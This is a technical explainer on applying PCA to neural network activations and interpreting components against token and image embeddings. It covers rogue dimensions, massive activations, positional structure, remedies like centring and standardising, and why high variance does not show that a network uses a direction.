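# Interpreting the principal components of neural network activations with token and image embeddings

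## What are principal components of activations, and what is an embedding space?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for describing each point in a dataset with fewer numbers than it has coordinates. It goes back to papers by Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. The method finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers who study neural networks apply it to activations, the vectors of numbers that a network's layers produce while processing an input. This practice is older than modern deep learning. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

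*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) illustrates PCA with the usual example, a ball on a spring filmed by three cameras from arbitrary angles. Together the cameras record six numbers per frame, but the ball moves along a single line, which PCA recovers from the recordings. The activations of a large language model have thousands of coordinates, and researchers hope that a modest number of directions can summarise them too.

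Naming the directions is harder. In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) analyze nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, where the first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and the second for 16.7%. All nine measurements enter the first component with the same sign, so they interpret it as overall size. The second contrasts lengths with heights and widths, which makes it an aspect of shape. They could interpret the components this way because every coordinate already had a name. The coordinates of a network's activations mostly have no names, so researchers compare a component with vectors whose meaning they think they know, such as the embeddings of words or images.

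### From a network to a matrix

The researcher picks a layer, runs the network over a set of inputs and saves the vector that the layer produces each time. Stacking n such vectors of d numbers gives a matrix X with n rows and d columns. (Some authors put the activations in columns, which transposes the formulas and changes nothing else.)

Each row usually stands for one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model, or one patch (a small square of the image) in a vision transformer. Other common choices include the last token of each prompt and the average over a whole text. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token in models that predict the next word, and the masked positions in models that fill in blanks.

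The choice of inputs and positions matters because PCA receives no other information about the network. Jolliffe and Cadima note that the dataset at hand defines the new variables. If every row comes from English text, a direction that separates English from French will show little variance and rank low, however important it is to the network on other inputs. If every token gets a row, frequent words fill much of the matrix. "The principal components of layer 12" therefore means the components of layer 12 on a particular set of inputs, at particular positions.

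### The computation

PCA begins by subtracting the mean activation μ from every row, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. From the centred matrix X_c comes the covariance matrix:

C = (1/n) X_cᵀX_c

Each diagonal entry of C is the variance of one coordinate, and each off-diagonal entry measures how two coordinates vary together. Many programs divide by n − 1 instead of n, which rescales all the variances by the same factor and leaves the principal directions unchanged.

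For any direction u of length one, the variance of the activations along u is uᵀCu. Maximising this quantity while holding the length of u at one leads to the eigenvector equation:

Cu = λu

The equation Cu = λu means that C stretches u by a factor λ without turning it. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ shows that λ is the variance along u, so the eigenvector with the largest λ is the first principal component. A covariance matrix with d rows has d such eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Sorting them from largest λ to smallest gives the components u₁, u₂ and so on.

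The score of an activation x on component k is u_k · (x − μ), its coordinate along that direction after centring. The explained variance of the component is λ_k divided by the sum of all the λs. Scores on different components are uncorrelated. The first q components span the q-dimensional subspace with the smallest total squared distance to the centred activations. Jolliffe and Cadima say that a common but subjective cut-off is to keep enough components to explain 70% of the variance. They also warn that the terminology is confusing, since statisticians often reserve "principal component" for the column of scores. Neural network researchers usually use the term for the direction u.

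Software often finds the principal components without forming the covariance matrix. It computes the singular value decomposition X_c = UΣVᵀ, which factors the centred matrix into two sets of perpendicular directions and a diagonal matrix of singular values σ. The columns of V are the principal components, UΣ contains the scores, and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are λ_k = σ_k²/n.

If u solves the eigenvector equation, so does −u. A component's sign is therefore arbitrary, and two programs can return opposite vectors for the same data. Describing a component by the words at its "positive" end covers only half of the axis, and which half depends on the sign the software happened to return.

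### An example by hand

For example, the activations (2, 6), (0, 10), (−6, 2) and (−8, 6) have mean (−3, 6). Subtracting the mean leaves (5, 0), (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (−5, 0). The average squared first coordinate is now 17, the average squared second coordinate is 8, and the average product of the two coordinates is 6. So C has the rows (17, 6) and (6, 8).

The eigenvalues solve (17 − λ)(8 − λ) − 36 = 0, or λ² − 25λ + 100 = 0, so they are 20 and 5. The eigenvector for λ = 20 has a first entry twice its second, so u₁ = (2, 1)/√5. The second component is perpendicular to it, so u₂ = (1, −2)/√5. The first component explains 20/25 of the variance, or 80%, and the second explains the other 20%. The first two activations have scores of about 4.47 on u₁ and the other two have scores of about −4.47, so the first component splits the data into two pairs.

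Leaving the mean in changes the principal components. The same averages over the raw points give a matrix with rows (26, −12) and (−12, 44), whose eigenvalues are 50 and 20. Its leading direction is (1, −2)/√5, which was the second component before and lies along the line from the origin to the mean. The new first component therefore mostly reflects the position of the cloud, which is the same for every input. In general, the uncentred matrix equals C + μμᵀ, so a large mean will dominate it. Some applications leave the mean in on purpose, so a reader needs to know whether the data were centred.

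Standardising divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation (√17 and √8 here), which turns C into the correlation matrix, whose off-diagonal entry is about 0.51. The leading direction becomes (1, 1)/√2 and explains about 76% of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima recommend standardising when the coordinates have different units of measurement, such as centimetres and grams, but this reason doesn't apply to activations. A direction found this way is also in the rescaled coordinates, so a researcher has to undo the rescaling before comparing it with an embedding.

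### Four embedding spaces

An embedding is a vector that represents an item, such as a token, an image or a caption, and an embedding space is the vector space that contains these embeddings. Work on principal components involves four such spaces, which are easy to confuse because papers call all of them "embeddings".

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their outputs to the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, Barez and colleagues write the stream at any layer as the input embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far.

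The stream starts with the input token embeddings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe these as a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, each row as wide as the stream. Older models add a vector for the token's position here, while most recent ones put position information into the attention blocks instead. At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one number per vocabulary item, called a logit, and the model computes the probability of each possible next token from these logits. The unembedding matrix also holds one vector of the stream's width per item. Some models reuse the input matrix as the unembedding matrix and others learn a separate one, so a token can have two different vectors in the same model.

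A contextual embedding is the residual stream at some layer while the model processes a text. The word "bank" has a single input embedding, but its contextual embedding differs between a sentence about loans and one about rivers, because the attention blocks add information from the surrounding words.

CLIP, the best-known model that produces joint image–text embeddings, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to place matching images and captions close together in a shared space. Each encoder has its own residual stream, and a learned projection maps the encoder's final vector into the shared space.

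| Space | What one vector stands for | Width | Direct dot product with a residual-stream component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input token embeddings | A vocabulary item, without context | Same as the stream | Yes |
| Unembedding matrix | A vocabulary item as a possible next token | Same as the stream | Yes |
| Contextual embeddings | A token in a particular text, at one layer | Same as the stream | Yes |
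| Joint image–text embeddings | A whole image or caption | Set by the projection, often different | No, the projection must come first |

A dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, so the vectors must have the same width. Equal width alone doesn't make the result meaningful. The reason to compare a component with token vectors is that the residual stream begins as an input embedding and ends at the unembedding matrix, a link that readouts such as the logit lens use. An ordinary language model has no such link to CLIP's joint space, and any match in width would be a coincidence.

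Whether we can compare a component directly with a token also depends on where the activations come from. The hidden layer inside an MLP usually has more coordinates than the residual stream, so a component found there must first pass through the MLP's output matrix.

### Features, superposition, autoencoders and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or an image patch showing fur. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions in activation space, and much later work follows it. On this view, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, where each weight is the strength of one feature. Barez and colleagues instead use "feature" for the network's representation of a concept, which they define as a geometric structure in activation space. That structure may be a single direction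 or a surface of a few dimensions, and they regard linearity as an approximation that holds only in some settings.

In superposition, a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, which a network can use to represent extra features if few are active at once. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates the idea as a sum of many sparse features along nearly perpendicular vectors and extends it to features that need several dimensions each. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates the effect in small artificial networks, but it remains a hypothesis in large language models. PCA returns at most d components, all perpendicular, so if superposition holds, it cannot give every feature its own component.

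A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, designed to deal with superposition and trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and activity in the list, so only a few entries are active for any one input. Each entry has its own direction in the original space, so researchers can compare the directions from an SAE trained on the residual stream with token embeddings, just as they do with principal components.

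Ablation removes a direction from the activations while the network runs, to see how the output changes. The two common methods differ in whether they centre the activations first. One sets the component's score to zero, which leaves the activation with the average value along that direction. The other removes the direction from the raw vector, including the mean. In the example above, ablating u₂ from (2, 6) the first way gives (1, 8), halfway between two of the observed activations. The second way gives (4, 2), whose coordinate along u₂ lies outside the range of all four. If the network then behaves oddly, the cause may be the unfamiliar activation rather than the loss of information.

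### What varies, what has a name, what the network uses

PCA shows only how the chosen activations vary. To establish that a person can name a component, we need a description that predicts which new inputs will score high on it and which will score low. Testing whether the network uses the component requires an intervention, such as ablation.

Published work sometimes treats concentrated variation as interpretability. Miller-Golub and colleagues measure interpretability by explained variance, such as the share that falls on the top two components of an image classifier's features or the number of components needed to reach 90%. These are reasonable measures of concentration, but they don't show what each component should be named. Rotating the whole cloud of activations leaves every λ unchanged but points each component towards a different set of token embeddings.

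Similarly, a direction with high variance is not necessarily one the network uses. Shlens lists among PCA's assumptions that large variances have important structure, and calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. It is reasonable for a ball on a spring recorded by three decent cameras, because the ball's motion produces more variance than the noise. It is not guaranteed to hold in a network, because C depends only on the activations at one layer, and Cu = λu does not include the weights of the layers that take those activations as input.

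## What do the largest components usually capture?

When activations come from general text, the leading components tend to reflect the mean activation, a few coordinates with very large values, a token's position in the text, and how common the token is. They often have little to do with what the text is about. These effects overlap, and a single token per text can determine the first component.

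Scale explains much of this. The residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 coordinates. If they were uncorrelated, and one had a variance of 100 while the other 767 had a variance of 0.1 each, the total variance would be 100 + 76.7 = 176.7. The large coordinate would be the first component and account for about 57% of the variance. Weak correlations would tilt the component slightly towards the other coordinates. The large coordinate's standard deviation is only about 32 times that of any other, but variance is the square of standard deviation, so its variance is 1,000 times as large.

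### The mean and word frequency

Researchers found some of these effects in word vectors before studying them in transformers. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined collections such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. The length of the mean vector is between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length, so all the words share a sizeable common part. After subtracting the mean, they found that a few directions still dominated and that the top two components encoded word frequency.

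Their remedy deletes both the mean μ and the top D components from each vector x:

x′ = x − μ − Σₖ (uₖ · (x − μ)) uₖ, summed over k = 1 to D

"All-but-the-Top" suggests deleting the top D components, where D is about d/100 and d is the number of coordinates, so vectors with 300 coordinates lose three components. The processed vectors did better than the originals on most tests of word meaning, but processed GloVe vectors did worse on RG65, a list of 65 word pairs with human similarity ratings. With so few pairs, the drop is only weak evidence that the deleted components contained meaning. But the procedure could delete meaning, since it removes the top D components whatever they contain.

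The frequency component probably comes from training. A word's vector changes most when the word appears in the training text, so the vectors of rare words stay closer to their random starting values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found an example of this in recent Llama and Qwen models, where the embeddings of some characters from rarely seen scripts were still close to their initial values. Rare words also affect PCA on an embedding matrix more than PCA on running text, because the matrix has one row per vocabulary item, however often the item appears.

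### Rogue dimensions

Contextual embeddings can be far more lopsided than word vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early transformers with 768 coordinates per layer. They then measured the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Because a dot product is a sum over coordinates, they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the similarity.

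A single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity in layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, while no coordinate contributed more than about a tenth in word2vec and GloVe. Timkey and van Schijndel call such dominant coordinates rogue dimensions, which they define as having a mean far from zero and disproportionately high variance. One of them averages 180 in XLNet's final layer, where the other coordinates average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

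Rogue coordinates vary a great deal between tokens, and this variance survives centring. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by deleting the top coordinate and recomputing the similarities. The new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's final layer, and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. If the coordinate were just a large constant, it would raise every similarity without changing which tokens are most alike, and centring would remove it.

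Much of the variation reflects position and punctuation. Rogue dimensions in all four models took distinctive values at the first token of the input, at full stops, or at both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. A first component that aligns with a rogue dimension may therefore mainly separate first tokens and full stops from other tokens.

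### Massive activations

Larger models have even bigger values in even fewer places. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a number in the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processed a short sentence, at most four of the about 40,000 numbers in a middle layer's output were massive. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2.

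These four massive activations always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, by contrast, have massive activations only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". In vision transformers, they tend to appear in fixed coordinates but at different image patches.

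A massive activation is the value of one coordinate at one token, whereas a rogue dimension is a coordinate considered across all tokens. A coordinate can be rogue because it has a few massive values or because it is moderately large at almost every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that exceed 6 at many tokens, and none of these were the coordinates with massive activations.

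A rough calculation shows that massive activations in one token out of 4,096 can dominate PCA. Over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each, the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507 and varied little between texts. If the first token of each text carries both, its vector is about 2,968 long. When a fraction f of the rows contains a fixed vector of length L and the other rows are near zero along it, the variance in that direction is f(1 − f)L², or about 2,150 for f = 1/4,096. The same measurements found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 at less extreme places. If each of the model's 4,096 coordinates has an ordinary standard deviation of 0.5, the ordinary variance adds up to 1,024, less than half the variance in the massive-activation direction.

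The first token of each 4,096-token text would then account for about two thirds of the variance. In 128-token texts, it would account for more than 98%. The score on the first component would be close to 2,968 at first tokens and close to zero elsewhere, so "first token of the text" would describe the component better than any list of similar words.

The same token also shifts the mean. In the token's largest coordinate, the shift is about 0.6 for texts of 4,096 tokens and about 20 for texts of 128. This fits *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), which reports that the mean concentrates on the massive coordinates in models with strong massive activations. A single token can therefore cause both a large mean and a few extreme coordinates.

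Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a related theorem about the uncentred activations of a single text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Projecting every vector onto the first token's direction gives a sum of squares M + αR, where α is the average squared cosine between the other vectors and the first, weighted by squared length. The largest squared singular value σ₁² is the maximum of this sum over all possible directions, so:

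σ₁² ≥ M + αR

If M is much larger than R, one direction must capture nearly everything. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause by removing the first layer's MLP output at the start token in LLaMA3 8B, which kept that token's vector within twice the length of the others. The entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

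Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the huge values to one or two early blocks, mainly their MLPs, in the Llama and Qwen models they studied. When a token's normalised activation h points close to a trigger direction s, the MLP adds approximately λ(s · h)² to each affected coordinate. λ is very large for only a few coordinates. These coordinates share almost the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

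The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block acts on it as a fixed linear map, which pushes almost any token towards s. Over 98% of vocabulary items spiked when they came first. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in early layers, with a similar result. Blocks near the end of the network cancel the spike by adding values of the opposite sign, so a middle layer and the last layer of the same model can have quite different first components. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. The position of that coordinate is fixed for each model.

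Recent models can have even larger values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma 3 above 65,536, which is beyond the range of float16. Activations saved in that format may contain infinities, which make the covariance matrix useless.

Massive activations are not inevitable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, using different designs. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Adding a normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation to 520 and perplexity to 9.8. Adding an input-dependent gate to the attention heads cut the largest activation to about 200, with perplexity almost unchanged. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening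 the gradients that flow through attention's value path also suppresses the spikes. Whether the first component of a new model is a massive activation therefore depends on how its developers built and trained it.

### Position, and information that lasts

GPT-2, like some other older models, adds a learned position vector to each token embedding. In its smallest version, three principal components account for about 91% of the variance of these position vectors, and the positions form a spiral when plotted along them. Two of the coordinates trace a circle, varying roughly like a sine and a cosine of position. The third changes gradually from one end of the context to the other, which stretches the circle into a spiral. Neighbouring positions therefore have similar vectors, while distant ones can still differ. PCA tends to produce wave-like components from any data that change smoothly, so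 the spiral alone doesn't show that GPT-2 uses a circle in its computations.

The token embeddings lie mostly outside these three dimensions. Adding a position vector therefore barely changes the information about the token, and a component of GPT-2's early activations can be almost purely positional. Models without position vectors lack this source of positional variance, although their first token often stands out for the reasons above.

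Position changes with every token, whereas the subject or style of a text lasts for many tokens. A preliminary experiment posted on a forum by a researcher in 2026 compared how long the scores on different directions persist across a text. It used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. For each direction, the researcher computed the autocorrelation of the scores, which is the correlation between the score at one token and the score a given number of tokens later. The direction's timescale is the distance at which this correlation first falls below a threshold.

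The 90th-percentile timescale was one token for the 256 leading principal components, the same as for 512 random directions. For directions fitted to stay correlated across tokens, it was 17 tokens. Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced this to one, so the persistence depended on the order of the text and not just its vocabulary.

The result follows from what PCA optimises. Any direction is a combination of components, s = Σ aₖuₖ, and its covariance with itself τ tokens later is:

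Σⱼₖ aⱼaₖ Γⱼₖ(τ)

Here Γⱼₖ(τ) is the covariance between the score on component j at one token and the score on component k τ tokens later. At τ = 0, every term with j ≠ k vanishes, because PCA makes the scores uncorrelated. At greater distances these terms need not vanish, and in the slow directions they add up. PCA doesn't use them, because it depends only on the covariance matrix, which stays the same if we shuffle the rows.

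The slow directions mostly tracked register, subject area, formatting and website boilerplate, though these labels come from inspecting a few examples. Only about 9% of the space spanned by the 31 slowest directions lay within the top 31 components, and 52% lay within the top 256. Yet deleting the top 256 components almost completely destroyed the persistence of newly fitted slow directions, while deleting 256 random directions barely affected it. In this one layer of one model, lasting information depended on many large components together, though hardly any of them lasted individually.

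### What the remedies remove, and what they can destroy

Researchers commonly deal with these effects by dropping first tokens, centring, standardising or removing the top components.

| Remedy | Works against | Leaves in place | Can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping first tokens | Massive activations at the start of a text | Spikes at delimiters or image patches, and most rogue dimensions | Evidence of what the network does with the first token |
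| Centring | A large shared mean | High variance, including rare huge values | Information about a constant the network may rely on |
| Standardising | Single coordinates on a large scale | Dominant directions spread over many coordinates | Real differences in scale, and small variations in a coordinate with spikes |
| Removing top components | The directions of greatest variance | Effects that rank below the cut-off | Any content in the deleted directions |

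Dropping the first token works only if the spike is there. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop of a text, but if the text begins with the model's special start token, they occur at that token instead. Whether dropping the first token works can therefore depend on how the researcher prepared the input. Filtering out rows with extreme norms is safer because it catches spikes wherever they occur.

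Centring does little to reduce rare spikes. In the LLaMA2-7B calculation, it would subtract about 0.6 from a value of 2,557. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still had exceptionally high variance.

They compared the remedies by checking how well the similarity of two words' vectors matched human judgments, using 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best, improving on the original vectors everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Removing the top seven components, following the d/100 rule, generally worked but gave poor results in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. RoBERTa did better when they removed only one component, but GPT-2 didn't improve significantly however many they removed. Replacing each value by its rank within the vector helped in every layer, but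 often less than standardising. Because the comparison tested only word similarity, it doesn't show which remedy yields components that people can name.

Some researchers still standardise activations. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in six models because rogue dimensions would otherwise dominate any subspace they estimated. When a coordinate's large variance comes from a few spikes, however, standardising also shrinks its ordinary variation. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the largest massive coordinate has a standard deviation of about 40, so ordinary variation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.01, and the analysis loses almost any information the coordinate contains about other tokens. Removing the rows with spikes before standardising avoids this.

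These remedies change only the researcher's copy of the activations, but similar changes inside a running network can break it. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and perplexity became infinite. Setting the same four activations to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. The network therefore depends on these values but not on their variation, so they act much like a constant bias term.

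The largest components partly serve to attract attention. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), clamping three massive coordinates throughout the network cut attention to the start token from 0.675 to 0.049, while attention from each token to itself and to the previous token hardly changed. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the first token's vector becomes nearly identical across inputs, and that letting it vary somewhat more improves performance.

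Timkey and van Schijndel got a different result when they set rogue dimensions to zero one at a time in the last four layers. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no influence on the models' predictions. The difference from the LLaMA2-7B result could come from the models or from the depth of the intervention, since a value that attention uses in the middle of a network may no longer matter once few or no attention blocks remain.

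## Does high variance mean that the network uses a component?

High variance does not necessarily mean that the network uses a component. A component's influence on the output depends on its variance and on how strongly the later layers respond to it, and PCA measures only the variance. A network can therefore rely on a component that hardly varies and make no use of the one with the highest variance.

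Let f be a number that the network computes, such as a logit, written as a function of the activation at some layer. Near the mean activation μ, a first-order approximation gives:

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + Σₖ gₖsₖ

Here sₖ is the score on component k, and gₖ is the slope (or gradient) of f along that component. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of f add up:

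Var(f) ≈ Σₖ gₖ²σₖ²

The component's variance σₖ² is the eigenvalue λₖ. A component with variance 100 and slope 0.01 contributes 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 to the output variance, while one with variance 0.5 and slope 1 contributes 0.5. If these were the only two components, the first would explain 99.5% of the variance in the activations but only about 2% of the variance in the output.

The formula covers only the effects of variation, so a component that never varies adds nothing to the sum, even if the network can't work without it. In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to their average values did no harm, but setting them to zero ruined the model.

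The slope at the mean can also mislead. If f = s² and the average score is zero, the slope at the mean is zero even though f depends only on s. Averaging the squared slope over all the data avoids this. For normally distributed scores, it estimates the variance of f as 4σ⁴, which is nonzero but twice the true value of 2σ⁴.

### Before and after the unembedding

Leaving the final normalisation aside, the last step of a language model is linear, so the formula is exact there. The unembedding matrix W turns the activation x into the logits Wx. Component k's share of the total variance in the logits is:

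λₖ|Wuₖ|² / Σⱼ λⱼ|Wuⱼ|²

A component's share of the variance after W is applied equals its share of the activation variance only if W stretches it about as much as the other components. Houghton and colleagues measured how much such shares change for parts of word representations, rather than for principal components. They took words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and averaged each word's activations separately for the two uses. They then split these averages into a part that belongs to the word, a part shared by all nouns or all verbs, and a remainder specific to the combination of word and use.

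In BabyLM 125M, a small model trained on the kind of text available to children, the noun–verb part made up 6.9% of this structure in the last hidden layer and 14.2% after the unembedding. The word's own part fell from 83.2% to 75.1%. In a comparison of subjects with objects instead of nouns with verbs, the shared part in another small model, Pythia 160M, shrank from 7.8% to 2.6%. The remainder was more stable, changing by at most 4.5 percentage points.

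Standardisation complicates some of these comparisons. In Pythia 1.4B, the noun–verb part rose from 8.4% to 13.5%, but its share in the hidden layer was already 12.4% without standardisation, so the unembedding may explain little of the rise. In BabyLM 125M, standardisation made almost no difference, so the doubling is better evidence that the unembedding increases the share.

Even a direction that accounts for a large share of the variance in the logits may have no effect on the network's predictions. This happens when the direction raises every logit by the same amount, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

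### Two features with the same job

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which features the network needs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) avoids this problem by training small networks on tasks with known features. In the simplest task, the input is a list of 32 bits and the network has two outputs. The easy output copies one bit. The hard output indicates whether the number of ones among four other bits is odd. The remaining bits are noise.

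In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output two features of its input, one easy and one hard. The network gets both right on inputs it has never seen, and its final layer reads both from the penultimate layer with a linear classifier. But when they used linear regression to predict the penultimate layer's activations from each feature's value, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. They also note that a network with two outputs can use at most two directions of its penultimate layer, so variation in all the others has no effect on its answers.

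PCA reproduces the imbalance, and activations plotted on the top two components form two clusters that differ only in the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just these two components, the network still got the easy output right every time, but the hard output stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Removing the top components instead harmed the easy feature more than the hard one. Training the network on additional easy features moved the hard one to lower-ranked components.

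They also checked that the network uses both representations. For each feature, they took the difference between the predicted activations with the feature present and absent, and added or subtracted multiples of this vector. This flipped the matching output for every input and didn't affect the other output unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change. If a feature is present in half the inputs, the variance it explains is a quarter of the squared length of its difference vector, so a tenfold gap in variance means one difference vector is about 3.2 times as long as the other. In the formula, the hard feature has a small σ and a large g.

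### Where the imbalance comes from

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. It learns the easy feature almost immediately, and a linear classifier can recover that feature with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network. The easy feature's variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it, especially while the network is getting better at the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrows the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

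The rest has to do with the number of ways to compute a nonlinear feature. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. A network can check that at least one input is on but not both, which discards the information about which one is on. It can instead detect "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately, which discards the difference between both inputs being on and neither being on. No transformation fully converts one set of activations into the other, because they discard different information. A network can therefore spread the computation of a hard feature over several directions, and a regression on the final answer misses much of it.

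Lampinen and colleagues tested this explanation by regressing on every combination of the relevant inputs (16 combinations for four bits) instead of on the answer alone. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first.

Rare features also explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Part of this difference is arithmetic because, as with massive activations, a feature present in a fraction p of the inputs adds variance in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor falls from 0.25 at p = 50% to 0.09 at p = 10%, so the feature's variance drops by almost two thirds even if the network uses it in the same way.

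The imbalance sometimes favours harder features. Some networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had slightly more variance for the hard feature. In one set of image tasks, ResNets (image classifiers with connections that skip layers) represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Similar networks without those connections favoured colour. In transformers, features with many possible answers accounted for more of the variance near the output. Researchers therefore can't infer importance from variance by applying a fixed correction for difficulty or frequency.

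A high-variance feature can still have more influence than a low-variance one on whatever people build on top of the network, even if the network itself needs both equally. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy, higher-variance one.

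Results from a more realistic network are mixed. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-18 trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They projected its activations onto increasing numbers of components and fitted three simple classifiers to the results. In the last three of the network's eight blocks, the two or three highest-variance components were enough for 90% of the best accuracy. In the later blocks, the components needed to reach that accuracy explained only 20% to 40% of the variance, so the classifiers did not need most of it. In earlier blocks, a linear classifier kept improving when given more low-variance components, so these must contain more than noise. These results show what information is available in the activations, but not whether ResNet-18 uses it.

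### Computation that PCA cannot detect

In principle, variance can be completely uninformative about a computation. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating with encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to what the same calculation on unencrypted data would have given.

A very limited form of homomorphic encryption handles only XOR. It encrypts the bits a and b as a XOR k and b XOR m, where k and m are secret random bits. XORing the two encrypted bits gives a XOR b XOR k XOR m, from which anyone who knows k and m can recover a XOR b. If k and m are independent fair coin flips, drawn fresh each time, the encrypted bits have the same covariance matrix whatever a and b are. PCA therefore reveals nothing about a or b, even though the calculation is always correct. Fully homomorphic schemes extend this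 to any circuit.

Encrypted calculation is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar constraints push trained networks towards simpler formats. The example shows what is possible, but it gives no reason to expect encryption inside a language model.

### Features of the activations or of the model

In a 2025 forum post, several interpretability researchers argued that the problem affects any method that decomposes a layer's activations in isolation, including PCA and sparse autoencoders. They claim that such methods tend to find features of the activations, which describe the statistics of the data at that layer. Researchers usually want features of the model, which its computations depend on.

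A component can have high variance without the network using it, partly because data contain more regularities than any finite network can exploit. For example, a network might receive pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treat the two numbers in each pair as unrelated. The curve would still be visible in the activations, and a researcher could easily mistake it for something the network has learned.

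Computation also creates structure in the activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. The post describes a layer of ten neurons whose weighted sum approximates x². The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. The nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect, but the activations alone don't show which direction matters.

A version with four neurons is small enough to work by hand. Write ReLU(z) for z if z is positive and zero otherwise, and let the neurons compute:

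h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 1), h₄ = ReLU(−x − 1)

The output h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ + 2h₄ equals x² exactly for the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If these five inputs are equally common, PCA on the neurons gives:

| Component | Share of activation variance | Scores at x and −x | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | Opposite | 0% |
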